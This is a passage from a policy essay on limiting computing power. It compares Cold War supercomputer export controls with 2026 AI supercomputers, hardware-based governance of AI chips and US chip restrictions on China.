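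The rating was simple, but two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in memory or in the speed of their internal links, and so in what they could do. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA study in which slightly over half of the test programs were too big to run on any of the workstations tried.

The limit of 195 MTOPS soon covered ordinary workstations. When President Clinton visited the manufacturer Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company was now building workstations that exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put the 1,500 MTOPS limit into American law.

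In January 1996 the United States replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Buyers in Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Those in Tier 2, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, civilian buyers needed a licence for machines above 7,000 MTOPS, and military and weapons buyers needed one above 2,000. The government would by default refuse licences for Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

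The Bureau of Export Administration raised the limits again in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). It raised them twice more, in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, and in a rule of March 2002. Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped the unit used to set the limits in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

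| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195, definition of a supercomputer | Fitzwater |
| February 1994 | 1,500, same definition | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| July 1999 (announced) | Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| October 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
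| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| April 2006 | Weighted TeraFLOPS replace MTOPS | Bureau of Industry and Security |

Between January 1996 and March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Yudkowsky's remark about yesterday's supercomputer and tomorrow's laptop fits this period well. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule.

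The last increase shows how the government was choosing limits by then. The new limit, 190,000 MTOPS, was exactly the performance of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected to this way of setting limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) criticized the executive branch for not clearly stating which security interests the various limits protected. Its *Export Controls* (2002) found that the case for 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available such computers were. Wide availability is a good reason to drop a limit that no longer works, but it doesn't show what purpose the next limit serves.

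The 2006 measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. This suits weapons simulation, whereas the TPP used in today's chip rules also counts operations on the shorter numbers common in AI. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's reasons for the new limit still did not fully meet the requirements Congress had set in 1997.

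### When a control is worth having

*Building on the Basics* offers a way to choose the number. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study, and its authors began with three premises that any such control needs:

1. Some problems important to national security can be solved properly only with a very powerful computer.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
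3. Something about the machines makes it possible to control them.

If either of the first two premises is false, there is no reason for a control, and if the third is false, a control will not work. The first and third premises also set a floor and a ceiling for the performance limit. The floor is the performance of the best machine that a country of concern can build, or can buy without anyone being able to track it. The ceiling is the performance needed for the least demanding important task that such a machine cannot do. A limit between the two denies the country something useful, but no such limit exists once the machines it can get are powerful enough for every important task.

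A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, several years old or sold through dealers, if thousands are in use, or if the owner can add processors without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues treated Silicon Graphics' Challenge series as one of the most powerful uncontrollable machines of 1995. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later expand it to 36 processors. They assumed that such a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale, when a second-hand market has developed.

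On this basis they put the floor in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military tasks, including developing acoustic sensors and some radar processing, needed around 7,000 or more. Another group, including military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts, needed between 10,000 and 15,000. A limit of 5,000 to 7,000 therefore made sense in 1995, and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers. But they forecast that the floor would pass the level needed for the first group within about two years and for the second by 2000.

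Many important tasks could already be done on machines too slow to count as supercomputers. Designers of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter aircraft, had used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, which the 1994 definition no longer counted as a supercomputer. Better algorithms can also let a smaller machine do the same job.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked adequate evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern might use them. The criticism has some merit. The study reports that Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they still knew where nearly all their machines were, and its main concern was that owners could upgrade them undetected. In testimony on the foreign supply of such computers, GAO also reported that American manufacturers had lost no sales in Tier 3 to foreign competitors. Its analysis suggested that Tier 3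 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The floor may therefore have been lower than the study claimed in 1995, although the desktops of 2004 leave little doubt that it was rising.

The test is useful beyond the Cold War because it can help check Yudkowsky's doubt that controlling a few very expensive machines would matter. Whether such controls would matter depends on the gap between the best machine an evader can get and the least powerful one that will do the job.

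### India's Cray and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. Accounts of the American response differ. According to *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the state centre that later built India's own machines, the United States denied the sale. A paper published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, mentions only delays in getting a Cray X-MP. Goodman and colleagues report that the weather bureau did receive an X-MP, under safeguards that kept the scientific community from using it. India probably received one restricted machine, late, that most of its scientists could not use.

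India launched a national supercomputing programme in 1987 and set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) the following year. The goal was a machine with a peak speed of a billion FLOP per second. India had no factories for fast processors, so its engineers linked many slower ones already on sale. They delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the cost at 370 million rupees, when an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million.

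For about 25 percent more than the price of one imported supercomputer, India had acquired the ability to build its own. The PARAM 8600 followed in 1992, with 64 processors and a peak of 1.5 billion FLOP per second. Peak speed overstates the practical performance of such machines, because programmers have to divide each problem among the processors, and C-DAC still had more than a hundred software developers working on applications and tools in 1995. According to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, C-DAC nevertheless sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. Goodman and colleagues list Russia among the countries that had one, so American restrictions on India had helped to create a supplier for another restricted country.

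The restrictions were meant to hold back nuclear weapons and missiles, but the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research group also built their own supercomputers, because the United States had blocked the use of Crays for nuclear and space research. Goodman and colleagues argue that a control also succeeds when it makes a rival pay more and wait longer, and India's programme did take about four years to deliver its first machine. However, the delay affected universities as well as weapons designers, and the weapons designers had a better chance of getting state money for a replacement.

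### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's nuclear laboratories could buy American computers instead of building their own. The 1996 reform left exporters to judge whether a buyer in Tier 3 was military, in which case the sale needed a licence at the lower limit. Arms Control Today reported that Silicon Graphics sent four machines worth $650,000 that September, without a licence, to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main weapons laboratories. At almost the same time, the White House was refusing requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to supply similar computers to the same laboratory, according to *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against proliferation.

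IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers to another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, in 1996 and told headquarters they were for oil-field research. Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that a subsidiary employee then installed at least 16 of them at the laboratory. The sales came to light in January 1997, when an official of Russia's atomic energy ministry boasted about them to reporters. Physics Today remarked that the United States might otherwise never have known about them.

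The penalties came slowly. In July 1998 the IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received a criminal fine of $8.5 million. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also lists a civil penalty of $171,000 and a two-year export ban, which the bureau suspended. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies in January 2003, more than six years after its shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000, part of which concerned sales to other countries. Russia refused to return the IBM machines, but moved them to a civilian computing centre in the same city under an agreement announced in September 1999.

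Russia was not a typical outlaw, since it already had thousands of warheads, but it was one of the few countries that could make good use of the machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few states have. A supercomputer is much less useful to a state without such data. Russia's atomic energy minister said the machines would help keep existing weapons safe and reliable, but nobody outside the laboratories could check this.

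Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and by requiring inspections after delivery. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports to supposedly civilian users under the new procedure. Inspections were harder to carry out. China allowed none until 1998, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress of a backlog of about 700, some for machines so old that they were no longer controlled. In one earlier case, a military research institute in Changsha obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, and the computer was later returned to the United States.

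### Clusters of ordinary processors

A limit on each machine works only if buyers cannot combine several permitted machines to match a forbidden one. By 1995, researchers were linking workstations over ordinary office networks and using free software from the internet to divide the work among them. For many applications, about 16 workstations could match a more tightly integrated computer. The MTOPS formula could not rate such a network.

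Goodman and colleagues observed that a network is no more controllable than its most controllable component, and most clusters had no controllable components. Their review of military research and development suggested that clusters or networks could do about two thirds of the projects adequately.

Clusters did not replace supercomputers at once. Their links were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside an integrated machine, in both bandwidth and latency. This hardly affected problems that split into independent pieces, such as some image analysis, but clusters did poorly at weather forecasting, where each processor constantly needs results from the others. A room full of workstations was also too large to use aboard an aircraft.

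The links between computers improved, and even the largest machines came to be built from commercial processors. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives reported that Chinese users were clustering less powerful American computers to get more speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no measure, including MTOPS, could capture the performance of such systems, and called for an end to the controls. GAO and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also wanted to abandon MTOPS, but they suggested alternatives, such as restricting the fastest network connections. These were harder to replace than processors because a few firms owned the technology and customers relied on those firms' support.

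### What the controls delayed and what they cost

The strongest evidence of delay comes from the Soviet Union. The most powerful computer it put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million FLOP per second with ten processors. The Cray-1 had a peak speed of 160 million in the 1970s. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, and they called the policy effective "beyond reasonable expectations". China started work on an equivalent of the Cray-1 in 1978. It had a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second in 1983, but it did not have one that ran 400 million FLOP per second until 1992.

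Some of this lag would have existed anyway. Soviet industry made poor microchips, and CoCom also restricted other technology that might have improved them, so nobody can say how many of the lost years were due to the computer rules. Conditions did favour the rules, because only two countries made the best machines, each sale was large enough to notice, and the makers' own engineers usually had to install and maintain the machines. Almost none of these conditions applied to a 32-processor server in 2002.

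The controls had a narrower effect on weapons than official statements implied. The first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and by 1995 no one could control access to the computing power needed for a working bomb. The controls could still slow countries that wanted more advanced warheads or needed very fast computing in ships and aircraft.

Critics often quoted a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate, cited in *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, that controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. That figure covers the entire export control system, of which supercomputers were a small part. Companies also argued that foreign sales paid for the research that kept them ahead. Their case was weaker by 2004, when licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to about $35 million, compared with $780 million of computer exports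 to that country. The licence figure was low partly because the government had already raised the limit above which computers needed a licence. None of these figures include the cost to scientists in restricted countries.

On balance, the controls were probably worth having until around 1990, when they kept rare machines from a hostile superpower and put little burden on people at home. The case for the later controls is much weaker. They delayed a rival from reaching a given level of performance by a few years and added some expense, and then the limit had to be raised. Supporters in Congress had a fair point that the United States should not equip its own adversaries, even if other countries might. But GAO found in 2000 that the government could not name the task it was trying to prevent, and without knowing that, it could not tell whether a limit was still useful.

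## The AI supercomputers of 2026: how few there are and how long a limit on them lasts

The Cold War limits on computers lost their effect because ordinary machines became powerful enough to reach them. A limit on AI supercomputers should last longer if only a few such machines exist and smaller ones cannot soon do the same work. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that rules might control a small set of extremely expensive computers, and such a set existed by 2026.

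### Colossus and its successors

The best-known example is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, began converting a former Electrolux building in April 2024, had 100,000 H100s there by early September, and had doubled the number of chips by February 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, reconstructs these dates in *Colossus 1* from satellite images, permits and company statements. The first stage took little more than four months, so a regulator who checked once a year could have missed the whole construction.

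*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus as the most powerful AI supercomputer known in March 2025 and reports that it needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Epoch AI valued its hardware at over $7 billion in June 2025. Three years earlier, the most expensive supercomputer, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had cost a reported $200 million.

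Colossus has since grown to 276,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch estimates its total capital cost at $12.9 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to take all of Colossus's computing capacity. A rule that licensed only chip owners would not have covered that change.

Colossus is no longer among the five largest sites. The most recent list from Epoch AI gives these:

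| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

SpaceXAI started clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost at $35.8 billion by August 2026, when the site had about three quarters of its present computing power. To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Even a project this large can move its most regulated part to a jurisdiction where approval is easier.

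If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one task at 40% utilisation, the site would finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about five hours. Five hours is a minimum, because Epoch counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. 750 H100s could finish the same run in 13 months. At the hardware price of Colossus, about $35,000 per chip, they would cost $26 million, which many companies could afford. So whether a run of this size needs an ultra-expensive machine depends on how long the developer is willing to wait.

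### Five hundred systems

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset because no comprehensive public one existed. The Top500, the traditional ranking of supercomputers, relies on voluntary submissions, and commercial databases are closed to public analysis. Pilz and colleagues count a system as an AI supercomputer if it is on one campus, has chips suited to training AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started operating.

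Under the 1% rule, the size a machine must reach to count as an AI supercomputer rises as the largest machine grows. One per cent of Colossus in early 2025 was the equivalent of 2,000 H100s, and one per cent of Colossus 2 is nearly 15,000. The number of "AI supercomputers" can therefore stay small while the number of machines above any fixed size keeps rising. Lawmakers would have to choose whether a limit applies above a fixed size or above a share of the largest machine.

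Pilz and colleagues found the systems by running automated Google searches, going through existing lists, and looking up each candidate by hand. The most useful sources were company announcements, Top500 entries with many GPUs, and Epoch's own records of notable AI models. They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, but calculated growth rates from only the 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they started up.

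The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Developers used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Each year, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

The study's weakness is its coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Coverage was better for the largest systems, and they found about half of those behind the 25 largest known training runs. But the national shares are right only if the missing systems are distributed across countries like the ones they found, which is most doubtful for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data for their own comparison, treated the Chinese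 figures as lower bounds.

More recent estimates based on different evidence give a similar picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This share is lower than the earlier figure for China, but the two measure different things and do not show that China fell behind. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

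Before any government capped compute, five American companies already owned more than two thirds of it. Anyone who objects that a limit would concentrate power has to compare the limit's effects with this starting point. A limit could entrench these companies by keeping out newcomers, but it could also hold them back if it applied to the largest machines.

The chips often belong to companies that are less famous for AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. A regulator who watched only those three developers would have missed about three quarters of the world's AI compute, including all of Google's and Meta's.

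### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the standard argument for regulating AI through computing power. Ansari (2026) draws on it and related work in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need physical installations that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can deny someone advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and operations. Data, algorithms and trained models are less detectable, excludable and quantifiable, because anyone with a copy can make more.

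The chip supply chain strengthens the argument because it depends on a few firms. Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made cutting-edge logic chips in 2023, and TSMC dominated. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres, a less demanding standard. The Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can influence a few of these firms has leverage over every large cluster.

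In the 1990s, Goodman and colleagues found that clusters of workstations could not be controlled because nearly all their components were uncontrollable. An AI cluster also consists of many small parts that fit in a van, but the most important part, the AI chip, comes from a handful of factories. In this respect, the comparison with enriched uranium is much better than Yudkowsky thought, at least for AI that needs such chips.

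Epoch AI's work is a fair test of whether these sites can be detected, because it is a private group with no legal power to enter them. It looks for candidates in company announcements, the news, social media and commercial databases, then examines satellite images and building permits. Where it does not know the number of chips, it can estimate a site's computing power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By September 2026 the 86 sites in its database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

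The method gets much weaker below about 100 megawatts. Colossus needed 139 megawatts to power its first 100,000 H100s, so a site with 70,000 could fall below 100 megawatts. A cluster of 750 H100s would draw about one megawatt and would not be identifiable from orbit. A government has better tools, including electricity meters, customs records and the power to demand answers. Even so, detection is easy only for machines about a hundred times larger than the smallest that can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a year.

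### What a government could enforce now

Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. Governments could use eight of them now, at least in a basic form, and most of these eight are administrative. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can refuse service. Inspectors can visit data centres. Regulators can meter electricity, follow trade data, restrict exports and require developers to report large training runs.

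Software can also help tell what a machine is doing. Classifiers that use signals such as power draw and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that test were not hiding anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who are. The reporting duties that Ansari finds in the European Union's AI Act and in a revoked American executive order also relied on developers or cloud companies to be honest. Neither government set up an independent way to check a reported amount of training compute.

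Some stronger tools look achievable within a few years. Servers at known locations could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. A registry could track each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. Limiting cluster size through external networking equipment also looks achievable in that time, which matters for proposals to cap privately held clusters.

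An international treaty would need more than this, and Ansari finds a mismatch between what it would need and what is ready. A government that does not trust another's word would want chips that count their own operations, cryptographic evidence of how a model was trained, or an off-switch that outsiders could operate. All of these still need research. The H100 already has such counters, but its makers meant them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

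Fast growth makes the last step easier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued and every new chip had a meter, then after two years unmetered chips would make up only about 16% of all the computing power ever sold. The hard part is getting the meters designed and agreed on while a few manufacturers still dominate, because a state that built its own advanced chip factories could leave the meters out.

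Perfect security may not be necessary. A national laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore suggests aiming, as international nuclear inspectors do, for hardware that shows evidence of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break. A compromised design or factory would be worse, since one change could affect a whole production run.

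The political objection to off-switches will be harder to meet than the technical ones. Countries that import chips would be giving the exporting country, mostly the United States, the ability to turn off part of their economy, which is an extreme form of uneven distribution. Some proposals would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

### Yesterday's supercomputer

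In September 2024, Colossus was the only site in Epoch AI's records with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2026, at least two dozen sites in those records had reached that size, and the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months. A limit fixed at 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered one site at first and at least two dozen less than two years later.

Few organizations had machines this large, though. Most of the two dozen belonged to Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The only one in China was Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which passed 100,000 in January 2026, 16 months after Colossus. On this evidence, very rich rivals are the ones who later match a leading supercomputer, and by then it may be only their second-best machine. There were still few enough sites on the list for a regulator to visit them all.

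Yudkowsky's remark is about how soon cheap machines can match the results of expensive ones, which depends on two trends that people often conflate. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and algorithmic progress brings better methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, that reach the same AI capability with less compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a factor of 1.4 a year for hardware and 2.8 a year for algorithms, which together make a given result about 3.9 times cheaper every year.

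The difference between the two rates has a large effect over a decade. The table assumes that someone owns a server with eight H100s, runs it at 40% utilisation, and spends the same amount on a new server whenever that helps. It shows how long it takes until a server bought on that budget can match the result of a large training run within one month.

| Training run to match | Time on today's server | Wait with cheaper chips only | Wait with better algorithms too |
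|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 years | 21 years | 5 years |
| One month on all of Colossus 2 | 15,000 years | 36 years | 9 years |

Neither trend is likely to hold steady for 36 years. Still, the comparison shows that a limit on supercomputers would stay useful for decades if Moore's law were the only trend, and that algorithmic progress cuts this to five or ten years. Yudkowsky's phrase emphasizes Moore's law, the slower of the two.

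The cost of training a small language model has already fallen a long way. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at $25,000 to $50,000, though their only source is an article on a technology website. Seven years of cheaper chips would bring that down to between $2,400 and $4,700. Adding seven years of algorithmic progress gives less than $4, which is probably too low, because the rate used is an average for the whole field and may not hold for one small model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since published two open-source projects, llm.c and nanochat, that people can use to train models of this kind. No practical limit on computing power could now stop a determined hobbyist from training a model as capable as GPT-2.

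Cold War regulators kept raising their limits because faster machines had become common. Because of algorithmic progress, a regulator who wants to keep a particular AI capability out of reach has to keep lowering the limit instead. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a cap that starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 580 after five years. Long before then, a rule that at first affected five firms would burden thousands of organisations, including ordinary companies and universities.

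The floor and ceiling that Goodman and colleagues proposed for the old controls also apply here. The floor is the best machine an evader can get. For a private group that might be a few thousand chips, while a large state can already get 100,000 or more. Nobody knows the ceiling, which here is the computing power needed for an AI that could escape human control, so a regulator today would be guessing, much as GAO complained the government was doing in 2000.

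Some AI weapons need very little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a single H200. It also describes a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find the radars and missile components on American destroyers. Limits on supercomputers would not prevent such systems. This is a good argument against using compute to measure every military danger, but it does not weaken the case for limiting the compute used for very general AI, the kind that worried Yudkowsky.

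### Do small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that "meek" models, built on small budgets, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best models in the world, even if the largest developers keep increasing their spending exponentially. This is a stronger claim than that old capabilities will get cheaper.

Their model begins with a scaling law, an equation that links the compute used in training to a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. With C for compute in FLOP, the equation is:

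loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of human text that no model can predict. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains above 1.7, so each one brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Now imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The small one spends $1,000 on every new model. The large one multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Working through the equation gives these results:

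| Years | Large developer's spending advantage | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The large developer's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the developer outspends its rival by ever larger multiples. The date of the peak depends on the scaling law's exponent but not on the starting budget. With an older scaling law, the advantage grows for about ten years.

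People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold a year. They also found that the gap on the MMLU-Pro test between models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best available models had narrowed sharply. Their evidence on training is weaker. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen, but they call the data inconclusive.

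The argument depends heavily on loss being a good measure of what matters. A model that imitates human text cannot do better than predict it perfectly, so all such models approach the same ceiling. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and on data that other models generate, and neither method has an obvious ceiling at the human level. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to these methods. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are hard to explain as better imitation of ordinary text.

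Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text, so learning it barely lowers a model's average loss. In a contest, a slightly better competitor may win almost every time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the large developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with many steps, where one error ruins the result.

Another reply is that the frontier also advances. Their equation already includes this, but the effect looks different when the gap is measured in years. The small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's grows 14-fold, so the small developer needs about 1.9 times as long to reach any given loss. It matches the leader's fifth-year model after nearly ten years and the leader's tenth-year model after 19. The delay therefore grows from under five years to more than nine, even as the difference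 in loss shrinks.

Which measure matters depends on the danger. If a certain level of ability is enough to design a pandemic virus, the date when small developers reach that level matters, however far ahead the leader is by then. If safety depends on careful developers using better models to find and repair weaknesses first, a nine-year delay helps a great deal. The estimate of a growing delay also assumes that the leader's spending on a single model keeps multiplying, from $1,000 to more than $190 billion after 15 years.

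Supporters of restriction could accept Gundlach and colleagues' practical conclusion that there is a "governance window", a period in which large organisations have a big advantage and rules can target a few of them. Trusted developers could use that time to study powerful models and prepare safeguards before everyone has the models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the window would also allow a small group to accumulate power. Their model is therefore a fairly good argument for using compute limits early, though it is also an argument against relying on them permanently.

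### Getting the result without the cluster

Some engineers doubt that the best AI still needs the largest machines. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a very large model that OpenAI trained on a huge new Microsoft cluster and released in February 2025. The model cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by July. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, impressed people far more, and Lockwood infers that it was trained on a smaller, older machine.

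Lockwood helped support the training of a massive model at Microsoft, so he knows the practical difficulties, but he now works for the technology company VAST and describes his talk as partly opinion. He attributes the continued building of giant clusters mostly to sunk costs, which do not easily explain why SpaceXAI doubled Colossus 2 between April and June 2026. The need to serve more than a billion users better explains much of the construction, so the size of a site does not show how large a training run its owner needs.

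His more useful point is that larger clusters finish training runs sooner. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000. Developers value this because they lose days instead of weeks when a run fails. A cap on cluster size would therefore slow research by making runs longer and allowing fewer attempts, but developers could still train most individual models.

Distillation also weakens a cap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Ansari cites an analysis in which a company trains a teacher above a legal threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A limit on large clusters still constrains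 whoever trains the first teacher, so it is better at delaying a new capability than at stopping its spread.

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. Gundlach and colleagues cite a hypothesis that this compute can substitute for training compute, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance the same. If that holds over a wide range, a model trained on a permitted cluster could perform like one trained on a forbidden cluster, though each answer would cost more. Separate copies of the model can do the extra work in many places, so a limit on linked chips barely affects it.

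Training across distant sites is the most direct challenge to a cap on cluster size. Ordinary training needs chips that exchange data constantly, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer and combine results less often. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These are much smaller than frontier models (GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020), and Ansari reports that it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up. But the big companies also have reason to improve them. Pilz and colleagues expect that, if trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need nine gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, and suggest that companies may spread training over several locations to find enough electricity.

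One proposal that Ansari describes would limit chips to less than one gigabyte per second of communication outside an approved group, compared with 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in the same server. This limit would be much less effective if distributed training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, as some recent research suggests. But splitting up a training run does not reduce the number of operations in it, and usually wastes some, so the developer still needs about as many chips in total. A rule that counts all the chips an organisation owns or rents is therefore harder to escape than one that counts the chips in a single building. It works only if cloud companies share their records, so that a regulator can see when one customer has rented from several of them.

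## US controls on AI chips for China: what was denied and what got through

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. These controls are the best available test of the "only outlaws" objection, because Chinese developers badly want the chips and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Like the Cold War controls, they test only part of the objection, because they did not restrict developers in the United States. But they do show how much computing power a rival with money and government support can still get.

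### From the first chip rule to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued its first general controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to stay within the limits. The October 2023 rule, which introduced TPP, covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts lawful deliveries to China in 2024 at roughly one million Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 of its own that year.

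In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but by August the Chinese government was warning companies not to buy the chip, and lawful sales did not resume.

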